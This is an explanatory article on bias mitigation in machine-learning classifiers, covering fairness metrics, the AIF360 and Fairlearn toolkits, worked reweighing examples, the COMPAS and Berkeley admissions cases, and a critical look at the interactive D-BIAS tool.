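# Human-in-the-loop versus automated bias mitigation: trust, accountability and user control

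## What is bias mitigation, and what can be automated?

Bias mitigation means changing a dataset, a model or the model's outputs so that the resulting decisions disadvantage some groups less. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that take a record about a person (income, education, past loans) and predict a category such as "will repay" or "will default". Lenders, employers and hospitals use these predictions to decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra care.

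Bias mitigation can be automated or human-in-the-loop. In automated mitigation, a developer chooses a fairness metric and a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination), and an algorithm then makes the corrections. In human-in-the-loop mitigation, a person inspects the system and decides on corrections while it runs. The case for human involvement starts with an objection to automation, which Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) relay in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*: automatic correction cannot count as fair because it settles on a narrow definition of fairness in advance. Whether human involvement also increases trust, makes somebody answerable for the result and gives users real control depends a good deal on what the algorithms do and where people make choices.

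### How a model picks up discrimination

A classifier learns from past cases in which someone has recorded the outcome, called the label. Training finds whatever combination of the other variables best predicts the label. If the people who produced the labels discriminated, a classifier that predicts the labels well will also predict that discrimination.

Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, from one of the main fairness toolkits (software libraries of metrics and mitigation algorithms), gives the example of a company that wants to rank job candidates by the reviews it expects managers to give them. If the company has hired few women, its data will include few women, and the model may be less accurate for them. A feature that predicts good work among men may also predict it less well among women. And if biased managers gave women worse reviews, the model can repeat that bias and still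 look accurate, because its accuracy is measured against those same reviews.

Gaps in the records can cause the same harm. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict a higher risk of postpartum depression for non-Hispanic white patients than for patients from ethnic and racial minorities. The likely reason is that clinicians screen and treat minority mothers less often, so fewer of their cases are recorded.

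Deleting the protected attribute before training usually fails to remove bias, because other variables, called proxies, carry the same information. In the United States, ZIP code tracks race closely. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2020), in *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, add that names track race and savings track age. If the labels differ by race, any variable that differs by race will help to predict them, and the training procedure will use it. Ionescu and colleagues point to mortgage lending, where automated underwriting systems that are not given an applicant's race still approve fewer minority applications. That gap could come from proxies, from real differences in applicants' finances, or from both. Deleting race from the dataset also makes it hard to check how the model treats different racial groups, as Fairlearn warns.

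### Measuring the gap

A fairness metric is a number that compares outcomes or errors between groups, or between similar individuals. For example, a metric could compare the hiring rates at a firm that hired 36 of its 60 past male applicants (60%) and 12 of its 40 past female applicants (30%).

Demographic parity (or statistical parity) means that the rate of favourable outcomes is the same in both groups. The statistical parity difference is the rate in the disadvantaged group minus the rate in the advantaged group. Here it is 30% − 60%, or −30 percentage points, and zero means parity. The disparate impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 0.5, and 1 means parity. The two measures can leave quite different impressions, since a firm that hires 2% of women and 4% of men also has a ratio of 0.5 but a difference of only −2 percentage points.

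Neither number takes any account of whether the decisions were right. For that one needs error rates. Suppose that 30 of the 60 men and 20 of the 40 women could in fact have done the job well, and that the 36 men and 12 women hired break down like this:

| | Could do the job | Of these, rejected | False negative rate | Could not do the job | Of these, hired | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
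| Men | 30 | 3 | 10% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The false negative rate, the share of suitable people whom the process turned down, is 40 points higher for women. The false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people whom it let through, is 20 points lower for women. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups. Which error matters more depends on the use. Ionescu and colleagues care most about false negatives, because a missed case in medicine can be fatal. In criminal justice, the worry is often false positives, people whom a model wrongly marks as likely to reoffend. The metrics can also conflict, so somebody has to choose between them.

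The table depends heavily on the supposition about who could do the job. A real firm rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A toolkit computes error rates against the label in the dataset, and if that label is the managers' past decision, a low error rate means only that the model's predictions usually match those decisions.

### Before, during and after training

Mitigation algorithms fall into three families according to where they intervene. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, base the choice among them on what the developer can access. A developer who can change the training data can use pre-processing, and one who can change the learning procedure can use in-processing. A developer who has the model only as a black box is limited to post-processing, which adjusts the finished model's predictions.

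*AI Fairness 360* introduced IBM's open-source library of the same name (AIF360), with nine mitigation algorithms and 71 metrics. The library's project page now has fifteen entries under mitigation. Fairlearn, which grew out of a Microsoft Research project, has a shorter list in its *Mitigations*, and its *v0.13.0* release notes add one more method.

| Stage | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing (weights the records); optimised preprocessing (edits features and labels); disparate impact remover (edits feature values but keeps the ranking within each group); learning fair representations (re-encodes records to hide group membership); fair data adaptation (adjusts features along a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which) | CorrelationRemover; PrototypeRepresentationLearner (the same re-encoding method) |
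| During training | Adversarial debiasing; prejudice remover (adds a penalty for discrimination); exponentiated gradient and grid search (retrain an ordinary model under a fairness constraint); a meta-algorithm that takes the metric as an input; rich subgroup fairness (covers combinations of attributes); sensitive set invariance and sensitive subspace robustness (similar people get similar outputs) | ExponentiatedGradient; GridSearch; AdversarialFairnessClassifier and its counterpart for predicting quantities |
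| After training | Equalised odds; calibrated equalised odds; reject option classification | ThresholdOptimizer |

CorrelationRemover targets proxies for the protected attribute. According to Fairlearn's *Preprocessing*, it fits a linear regression that predicts each permitted variable from the protected attribute, and keeps only the part that the regression doesn't explain. If the men in a dataset average ten years of experience and the women seven, the method keeps each person's distance from their own group's average. A setting called alpha controls how much of the correlation is removed. The method handles only linear relationships, so a model that can use nonlinear patterns may still recover the attribute.

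Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The first predicts the label, and the second is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions. Training penalises the first model whenever the second succeeds.

Reject option classification is a blunt method applied after training. It takes the cases nearest the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and gives the favourable outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else. If women are the disadvantaged group in a hiring model with a cut-off of 0.5 and a band from 0.4 to 0.6, a woman who scores 0.45 gets the job and a man who scores 0.55 does not. ThresholdOptimizer also acts after training, adjusting a classifier's predictions separately for each group until the chosen fairness metric is equal across groups. It needs the protected attribute to do this, so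 a column that a cautious developer would have deleted becomes an input to the decisions.

Some of Fairlearn's algorithms also make partly random predictions, because many definitions of fairness are impossible to satisfy otherwise. An applicant run through the same model twice can get two different answers.

Fairlearn and AIF360 are both still available, but Fairlearn has been updated more recently. Fairlearn's own comparison, current to June 2026, lists its latest release as version 0.14.0, from that month, and AIF360's as version 0.6.1, from April 2024. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* page lists AIF360 as a project and doesn't mark it "archived", as it does a few others. AIF360's project page specifies Python 3.8 to 3.11 and Fairlearn requires 3.11 or later, so a team that wants both in one environment needs Python 3.11.

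### Reweighing, worked through

Reweighing is the easiest of these methods to follow by hand. Kamiran and Calders described it in 2012, along with deleting the protected attribute, resampling the data, and "massaging", which changes labels. For the 100 applicants above, massaging would relabel about seven rejected women as hired and about seven hired men as rejected. Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training.

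The weight for a record depends on its group *s* and its outcome *c*. It is the number of people who would be in that cell if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number who are actually there:

$$w(s,c) = \frac{N_s \times N_c / N}{N_{s,c}}$$

The firm hired 48 of its 100 applicants. If sex had made no difference, it would have hired 48% of the 60 men, or 28.8 men. It hired 36, so each hired man gets a weight of 28.8 / 36 = 0.8. The same calculation gives the weights for hired women, rejected men and rejected women.

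| Cell | Actual count | Expected count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Hired women | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 20.8 | about 0.74 |

In training, each hired woman now counts twice as much as each hired man. The weighted hiring rate is 48% for both men (28.8 / 60) and women (19.2 / 40). The weights always equalize the rates because they turn every cell's count into its expected count, which gives every group the overall rate.

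That guarantee covers only the weighted data. The model still receives proxies as inputs, and its predictions may not be equal. Reweighing also requires a model that can use weights, as stated in its entry in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on mitigation methods. Bellamy and colleagues tested reweighing on three standard datasets (census incomes, German credit records and American reoffending records), with 25 random splits of each. It improved both parity metrics in the training data every time, and it generally made the trained models fairer with little loss of accuracy. The gain was smallest on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records.

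In the example, the 30-point gap closes because the women's rate rises by 18 points and the men's falls by 12. The smaller group always moves further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's. This is presumably the intended result when the smaller group is the disadvantaged one. Ionescu and colleagues studied the opposite case, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. In one setting, a minority making up 20% of patients had a condition at a rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighing pulls the minority's rate down towards the overall rate of 10.7%. The minority's false negative rate rose by six points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups shrank, but roughly three quarters of the improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer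 monitoring only that figure would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

These simulations use perfect labels, which real records rarely have. If doctors under-record a minority's cases, the data understate that group's true rate, and the same formula may partly correct the error. The algorithm cannot distinguish accurate labels from under-recorded cases, so someone has to know how the records were produced.

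### From one click to continuous steering

Most tools fall somewhere between "automated" and "human-in-the-loop". The web demonstration that Bellamy and colleagues built for AIF360 is the closest to one-click correction. A visitor picks one of three datasets, sees charts of five metrics for two protected attributes, picks a mitigation algorithm and gets a report of the bias before and after mitigation. An earlier mock-up also let visitors choose the attributes and the metric, but these choices overwhelmed even people who knew AI, so the designers made them instead.

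Developers who use a bias mitigation library directly must make some of the choices themselves. AIF360 requires the developer to specify which attribute to protect, which group has the advantage and which outcome is favourable. Fairlearn also leaves the data scientist to specify the relevant groups, and has no automated tool for choosing among its algorithms. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a package that automates more of the work and can start from little more than a dataset. It splits the data, tunes and trains many models, plots them by fairness and performance, and highlights the one with the best trade-off.

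Fairkit-learn, which Johnson and colleagues built on top of AIF360, automates the search for models and leaves the final choice to a person. In one demonstration on reoffending data, it trained about 80 models, discarded every model that another one beat on both accuracy and fairness, and displayed the remaining seven. By choosing a different model from the seven, a user could raise fairness, measured by the disparate impact score, from 45% to 69%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 63%.

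At the far end, people change the model's behaviour by reacting to its decisions. In the system Taka and colleagues tested, users browse loan decisions, mark them fair or unfair and adjust how much each variable should count, and the software retrains the model on their feedback. Who selects the cases matters a lot. In active learning the system picks examples for a person to label, whereas in interactive machine learning people pick their own and the model updates in quick, small steps as they go.

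### Who is in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers people with very different powers. The data scientist chooses the metric, the algorithm and the model, and most fairness tools, including AIF360, assume this kind of user. A domain expert, such as a loan officer or a social worker, may know nothing about equalised odds but does know why a variable is in the file and whether the records are reliable, information that reweighing lacked. Taka and colleagues had earlier designed one interface for loan officers and another for potential loan applicants, whom the decisions affect. Affected people can say what seems unfair to them, but studies often use substitutes for them. The 58 participants in the first of the two *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* studies were recruited through an online platform and paid £5 for half an hour, and none had a loan that depended on the result.

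An overseer of individual decisions sees the model's recommendation on one case at a time and accepts or overrides it, without changing the model. Overseers can catch errors that no metric would register, such as a misread payslip. But they may never see a 30-point gap in hiring rates, because it shows up only across many cases. A person's job title does not determine which role they have. A loan officer acts as a domain expert when helping to redesign the model and as an overseer when signing off the day's applications.

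## What do fairness metrics leave out?

Critics of automated mitigation make two complaints about fairness metrics and often conflate them. The first is that no metric can settle what counts as fair. The second is that even a well-chosen metric measures only the decisions, not whether anyone understands the system, can challenge it or must answer for it. Ghai and Mueller (2022) make both complaints within a few lines of *D-BIAS*, a paper that presents an interactive mitigation tool. They argue that fully automated methods cannot achieve fairness because it depends on context, and that existing methods give people so little insight and control that trust and accountability suffer. A person could accept either complaint and reject the other, and the evidence for each is quite different.

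### Two reasonable metrics can conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend. This share is called the rating's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).

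Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how this can happen with an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the precision, the false negative rate (FNR) and the base rate *p*, which is the share of a group who reoffend:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

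| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| All rated high risk (precision 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. A developer could remove that gap by letting group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, but then half of the 320 people rated high risk in group B would not reoffend. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the precision at 0.8 would also remove the gap, but the model would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who reoffend. Neither change is obviously fairer than leaving the model as it is, and the equation doesn't determine which option is fairest. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept,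 not a statistical one".

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so a panel of human experts would face the same limit. Putting a person in the loop therefore doesn't remove the conflict, though it may change who decides which condition to give up.

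How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the conflict. The base rates in Chouldechova's COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the table's precision and false negative rate, those base rates would give false positive rates of about 21% and 13%, a gap of 8 points instead of 15. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting metrics at once, if small disparities were acceptable.

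Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a weighted sum of the three violations equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a difference in group shares, provided the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between score and outcome. In the example above, group A makes up 71% of the people who reoffend and 38% of those who don't, so the difference in shares is 33 percentage points. A mitigation algorithm that leaves the error unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one metric to another, and one that makes the model less accurate increases the total. In tests on benchmark data, many interventions mostly moved unfairness between metrics. Violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a small total can hide two large violations.

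Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that passing a finite checklist of metrics never certifies a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. If the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal the difference, though that comparison may be one that nobody would care about. Smola and Smola also show that the largest difference that can go unnoticed shrinks as a developer adds the best criteria, so a library with 71 metrics, like AIF360, can leave less room for hidden differences.

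### What caused the gap?

People who agree on a metric may still disagree about what a gap means. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. By demographic parity, this is a gap of almost ten points against women. When the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the departments separately, the disadvantage disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

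Suppose one university department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, and neither considers sex in its decisions. If 80% of the men and 30% of the women apply to the easier department, and the rest apply to the other, the university will admit 52% of the men and 32% of the women.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes a common way to judge whether Berkeley treated women fairly in admissions. Researchers draw a causal graph with two routes from sex to admission, then label the direct route unfair and the route through choice of department fair. They can't get those labels from the data. Bickel and his colleagues themselves wrote that socialisation and education pushed women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses that passage to argue that one can still judge the outcome unfair,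 though the fault would lie outside the admissions committees.

The direct effect of sex on admission is also hard to establish. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that comparisons within departments can mislead if something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) allowed for such hidden factors and tested the figures for the six largest departments. Under their assumptions, certain patterns in the figures would have shown that sex directly affected admission. They found none of those patterns, but hidden factors could still be masking a direct effect, so they conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from this dataset.

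An algorithm that equalised Berkeley's overall admission rates would have had to favour women within departments that may already have been treating them equally. Whether that would be a good idea depends on facts about the departments and on what a university owes its applicants. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, but they may not need an interactive tool to do so, since Bickel and Kruskal used only tables and an argument.

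### Why courts don't use a formula

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains that EU non-discrimination law requires a claimant to show that a harm has happened or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with how others in a similar situation fare. The accused party must then justify the practice or refute the claim. Courts decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. The paper calls this "contextual equality" and regards the flexibility as deliberate. A developer who sets the groups and the metric in a toolkit is therefore making choices that the law leaves to judges.

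According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric, and it may accept a system that fails one if the disparity has a legitimate aim, an objective justification and proportionate means.

Wachter and colleagues want courts to use more statistics. They worry that flexibility in choosing a fairness metric allows a would-be discriminator to pick whichever one looks best. They also point out that people often don't know an algorithm has discriminated against them. A jobseeker, for example, can't notice an advertisement that never appeared. They propose a standard baseline called conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the department they applied to. Judges would still interpret the result, and somebody would still have to decide which respects are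 relevant, which is what people disagree about in the Berkeley case.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the normative assumptions behind fairness metrics often remain implicit, as do those behind EU case law.

### Identical scores, different systems

The complaint about trust and accountability would survive even if everyone agreed on a metric. Imagine two lenders that run the same model on the same applicants. At one of them, nobody can explain the model, rejected applicants receive a form letter, and the contractor who chose the fairness metric has left. The other publishes the reasons for its choices, names a manager who has to defend them, and hears appeals. The two models have identical scores on every metric in AIF360 or Fairlearn, because those metrics work from the data, the predictions and group membership. (If appeals succeed,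 the lenders' final decisions will begin to differ, but the models' scores will not.)

Philosophers have long distinguished the fairness of a result from the fairness of the process behind it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which any outcome of a just process is just. The same survey collects metrics for procedural fairness, many based on explanations of which variables drove a decision. These metrics measure parts of the process that the usual outcome metrics leave out. Taka and colleagues list a third kind of fairness, interactional fairness, which means treating people with respect.

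An overall fairness score is of little use to a person who wants to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change, from contestation, where the person thinks it is wrong. A loan applicant has recourse if told that paying off £2,000 of debt would secure the loan. But if the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, they need to contest the decision, and knowing that false negative rates match across groups won't help. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that audits have a similar limitation because they examine whole populations, and that even an explanation of the individual decision is not enough to contest it.

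Public rules can also fail to provide remedies or ways to contest a decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites research on New York City's bias audits, which established that firms had followed a procedure but left remedies to other mechanisms. It also cites a study of Canada's federal register of AI systems, which found that the register makes the systems visible but gives people no way to contest a decision.

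Group fairness scores don't show which individuals gain or lose from mitigation. *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation* (Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues, 2024) presents a demonstration that runs several mitigation algorithms on the same data and sorts people by how their predictions change. Some people get the same effect from every algorithm, whether their prediction improves, worsens or stays the same. For others, the effect depends on which algorithm a data scientist chooses.

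A good fairness score is therefore no evidence that people can understand a system, contest its decisions or hold anyone responsible. An organisation that cares about those things has to check them separately. Human-in-the-loop mitigation doesn't necessarily provide them. The more accountable lender could have used a fully automated pipeline, and the other an interactive tool. Vejsbjerg and colleagues see the ability to log people's choices for scrutiny as an advantage of human involvement, but a script that runs AIF360 also leaves a record of its settings.

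Fairness metrics also leave out who gets control. The tool that Ghai and Mueller built gives it to the person who prepares the data, while a right of appeal gives it to the applicant. The distinction seems to matter to people. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest decisions made a process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Appeals may not do much for trust, however. In research with benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly. That need not count against appeals, because people are right to distrust a bad system.

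### Why keep the metrics?

A fairness metric is explicit and repeatable. To report a 30-point gap in hiring rates, a firm has to state which groups it compared and what it counted as a good outcome, and an outsider with the same data can repeat the calculation. A user's impression that a tool is fair can't be checked this way. Ghai and Mueller expect people to trust a system more if they can adjust it, even if their changes make it work less well. If so, a pleasing interface could raise trust while the results get worse, and the user might need a metric to notice.

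*Access Denied* (2025) argues that even simple group metrics push people to clarify their assumptions and can expose disparities. It adds that these benefits depend on auditors choosing a measure that suits the context, using appropriate data and interpreting the result in context. Even then, estimates from datasets of typical size can be very uncertain. Outside checks matter because developers have reasons to ignore unfairness. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that external evaluators can raise fairness concerns that conflict with a company's profits or with how it describes itself.

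Amsterdam's attempt to predict welfare fraud shows what fairness metrics can detect. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) investigated the city's Smart Check system, which was meant to be a model of responsible AI. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a system with 15 data points, a published bias analysis and an employee who checked what the algorithm flagged. The city found biased results in testing and revised the algorithm. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system. One critic, de Zwart, objected that the system threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix, and good fairness scores would not have answered that objection.

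In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) take a middle position. They discuss automated machine learning (AutoML), software that selects and tunes models, and particularly versions that include a fairness metric among their goals. They agree with much of the criticism. An employer could achieve demographic parity in interviews by inviting the least qualified women, who probably wouldn't get the job. A developer could equalise false positive rates by making more mistakes about the better-off group, which helps nobody. Some of the most important choices come before there is a model to measure. A city can use machine learning to look for welfare fraud or to find people who qualify for benefits but haven't applied. A court worried about false positives can send people to community service instead of jail.

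Weerts and colleagues think an imperfect metric is often better than ignoring fairness, because refusing to quantify it would continue current practice. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) similarly argues that an organisation must justify its choice of metric but shouldn't give up metrics altogether. Automation can also prevent coding errors in the evaluation and show a team the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The evidence that automation works is fairly limited, since researchers have typically tested these systems on one to four datasets.

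Weerts and colleagues see automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system's suggestions too readily, as the main danger in use. It can occur even with tools designed to help people understand models. In a 2020 study they cite, practitioners took the output of such tools at face value instead of investigating further. They recommend adding friction to make users stop and think, and warning users when there is too little data to support a fairness result. They also hope that automation will free practitioners to spend more time on the data, the choice of metric and the people affected. They don't test whether practitioners would use the time that way, and they acknowledge that organisations may prefer to deploy the model sooner.

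## How does an interactive mitigation tool work?

D-BIAS, which Ghai and Mueller built, corrects the training data, as reweighing does. Reweighing uses one formula to close the whole gap between two groups. D-BIAS instead shows the user a causal graph of the data and lets them choose which influences to remove. A firm might want to stop sex from affecting hiring directly, for instance, but still let work experience count, even if men have more of it. The user edits the arrows in the graph, and the tool rewrites the records to match.

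### Drawing the graph

The user loads a table, picks a yes-or-no outcome and asks for a graph. D-BIAS then runs the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts by linking every column to every other. It removes a link whenever a statistical test finds that two columns are unrelated, either overall or among people who are alike in other respects. For example, if savings and job offers rose together only because both rise with age, the algorithm would remove the link between them after comparing people of the same age. A set of rules then turns as many remaining links as possible into arrows.

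Data alone often isn't enough to determine which way an arrow should point. In Ghai and Mueller's graph of US census incomes, seven links had no direction and two arrows looked backwards. One ran from marital status to gender, implying that marital status affects gender. The user can fix such errors by adding, deleting, reversing or directing links. After each edit, D-BIAS shows the change in the graph's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. A negative change means a better fit.

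D-BIAS also fits a regression for each column that has arrows leading into it, using the columns those arrows come from (its "parents") as predictors. Each parent's coefficient gives the strength of its arrow, and D-BIAS draws stronger arrows as thicker lines.

### Choosing which paths to cut

So far the user's corrections have changed only the graph, not the data. The user then switches the tool from its "refine" stage to its "debias" stage, where every edit to an arrow also changes the data.

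The user can ask for all paths that lead from the protected attribute to the outcome. Ghai and Mueller always treat a direct arrow between the two as unfair. A path through another column, like the one through choice of department at Berkeley, may be fair or unfair, and the user has to judge which it is.

In the census data, Ghai and Mueller found four paths from gender to income. They deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. They kept the arrow from hours to income, because they thought it reasonable for people who work longer to earn more. The tool would also have let another user keep the arrow from gender to hours, on the grounds that an employer doesn't control how many hours people want to work.

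Users can delete an arrow or use a slider to weaken it by any amount up to 100%. The slider can also strengthen the arrow, so a user can make the data more biased.

### Rewriting the records

D-BIAS recalculates any column whose incoming arrows the user has changed, along with every column further downstream. It copies the rest from the original data. The new value *y* for each person comes from this formula:

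$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i x_i + c + \sum_i (1-\alpha_i)\,\beta_i r_i$$

Here *x* is the person's value in a parent column, β is the strength of the arrow from that column, and *c* is the regression's intercept. The slider sets α, which is 1 for an untouched arrow, 0 for a deleted one and up to 2 for a strengthened one. The last term adds random noise, where *r* is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as *x*.

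Suppose a column has one parent, with β = 0.5 and *c* = 2, and a person's value in the parent column is 10. With the arrow intact, the formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7.0. The user then weakens the arrow by 65%, so α is 0.35, and the random draw for this person happens to be 6:

$$0.35 \times 0.5 \times 10 + 2 + 0.65 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 1.75 + 2 + 1.95 = 5.7$$

Someone else with the same 10 in the parent column might draw a 12 and get 7.65. The result now depends less on the parent column and more on chance.

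Without the noise, deleting a column's only incoming arrow would give everyone the same value, the intercept. The noise also keeps the column's average unchanged, because *r* and *x* have the same mean, but it doesn't preserve the spread. With α at 0.35, the standard deviation of this parent's contribution shrinks to about 74% of what it was.

D-BIAS therefore rescales each recalculated column. For numbers, it restores the original mean and standard deviation. If both the original and new columns have a mean of 6, but the standard deviation has fallen from 2 to 1.5, then a value of 5.7 becomes 6 − (0.3 / 1.5) × 2 = 5.6. For categories, such as hired or rejected, it adjusts the predicted probabilities step by step until the number of people in each category is close to the original. One group's gains therefore come almost entirely from another group's losses, as in reweighing.

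### Results on three datasets

Ghai and Mueller tried the tool on an invented hiring dataset, a random sample of the census data and the COMPAS reoffending data. Each cell in the table shows the result of deleting the protected attribute, then the result with D-BIAS.

| | Hiring, by gender | Census income, by gender | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 4,000 | 3,000 | 6,150 |
| Gap in outcome rates (points) | 11.12 → 1.66 | 19.32 → 6.24 | 12.07 → 11.12 |
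| Gap in false negative rates (points) | 14.26 → 1.37 | 17.98 → 2.33 | 23.07 → 0.68 |
| Gap in false positive rates (points) | 6.82 → 3.63 | 22.53 → 1.90 | 16.89 → 1.55 |
| Similar people with different outcomes | 19.09% → 12.93% | 17.92% → 4.80% | 33.90% → 2.19% |
| Accuracy | 77% → 77% | 82% → 75% | 67% → 63% |
| Data distortion | 0% → 6% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 13% |

Data distortion is the average difference between a person's original record and the new one, on a scale where 0% means identical.

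In the census sample, 12% of the women and 31% of the men earned more than $50,000. After the edits, 21% of the women did, and the gap fell from 19 points to 6. The men's rate must have dropped to about 27%, since the total barely changes. A milder set of edits, which deleted the arrow to marital status but only weakened the other two, by 25% and 75%, left a gap of 9 points and a distortion of 11%.

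The model trained on the edited data was 75% accurate, down from 82%. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would do about as well, because about three quarters of the people in the sample earned $50,000 or less. But the model trained on the edited data still distinguishes some high earners. Its F1 score, which reflects how well a model finds high earners without too many false alarms, fell only from 0.69 to 0.63. Ghai and Mueller measure both scores against the original outcomes, which may themselves be unfair.

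The hiring data gave the clearest result. Ghai and Mueller had built discrimination into the data, so that 26% of the men and 15% of the women got the job. Deleting the arrow from gender to job cut the gap from 11 points to 6. The remaining gap came through degree subject, because few of the women had studied computer science. When Ghai and Mueller also deleted the arrow from gender to subject, the number of women with computer science degrees rose from 135 to 389, and the number of men fell from 799 to 545. The total stayed at 934, as the rescaling is designed to ensure.

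Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrows from race to prior offences and to the seriousness of the charge in the COMPAS data, but the gap in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants hardly changed, probably because of an earlier edit. The algorithm had drawn an arrow between age and race because the white defendants in the data were older on average. Ghai and Mueller attributed this to skewed sampling and removed the arrow in the refine stage, which does not change the data. The age difference therefore stayed in the records, and any effect of age on reoffending could keep producing a racial gap. Ghai and Mueller also attributed the link between gender and marital status in the census data to sampling, but they deleted that arrow in the debias stage, which changed the data. A user with the switch set to the wrong stage could easily make the same kind of edit and get the opposite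 effect.

### How strong is the comparison?

Ghai and Mueller compared D-BIAS only with a very weak benchmark, deleting the protected attribute, which usually fails because other attributes act as proxies for it. They didn't run reweighing, adversarial debiasing or any of AIF360's other algorithms on the same data, and their ten-person user study didn't include one either. The results show that D-BIAS can do better than this minimal step, but not whether a person with a causal graph can do better than an automated method.

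The benchmark, deleting the gender column, could not change the gap in outcome rates, because Ghai and Mueller calculate that gap from the outcomes recorded in the dataset, such as who got the job. They calculate the gap after D-BIAS from the edited dataset, so the 6-point gap in the census case is between simulated people. A model trained on that data could make decisions with a larger or smaller gap.

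Some of the other gains probably come from the simulation itself. Real outcomes vary for reasons that aren't in the data, and an ordinary regression has an error term for this. The D-BIAS formula adds noise only where the user has altered an arrow. If a column is downstream of an edit but its own incoming arrows are untouched, everyone with the same values in the parent columns gets the same new value, which alone would make similar people's outcomes more alike. The results fit this explanation. The share of similar people with different outcomes fell by roughly three quarters or more in the census and COMPAS cases, where nobody altered an arrow leading into the outcome, but by only a third in the hiring case, where Ghai and Mueller deleted such an arrow.

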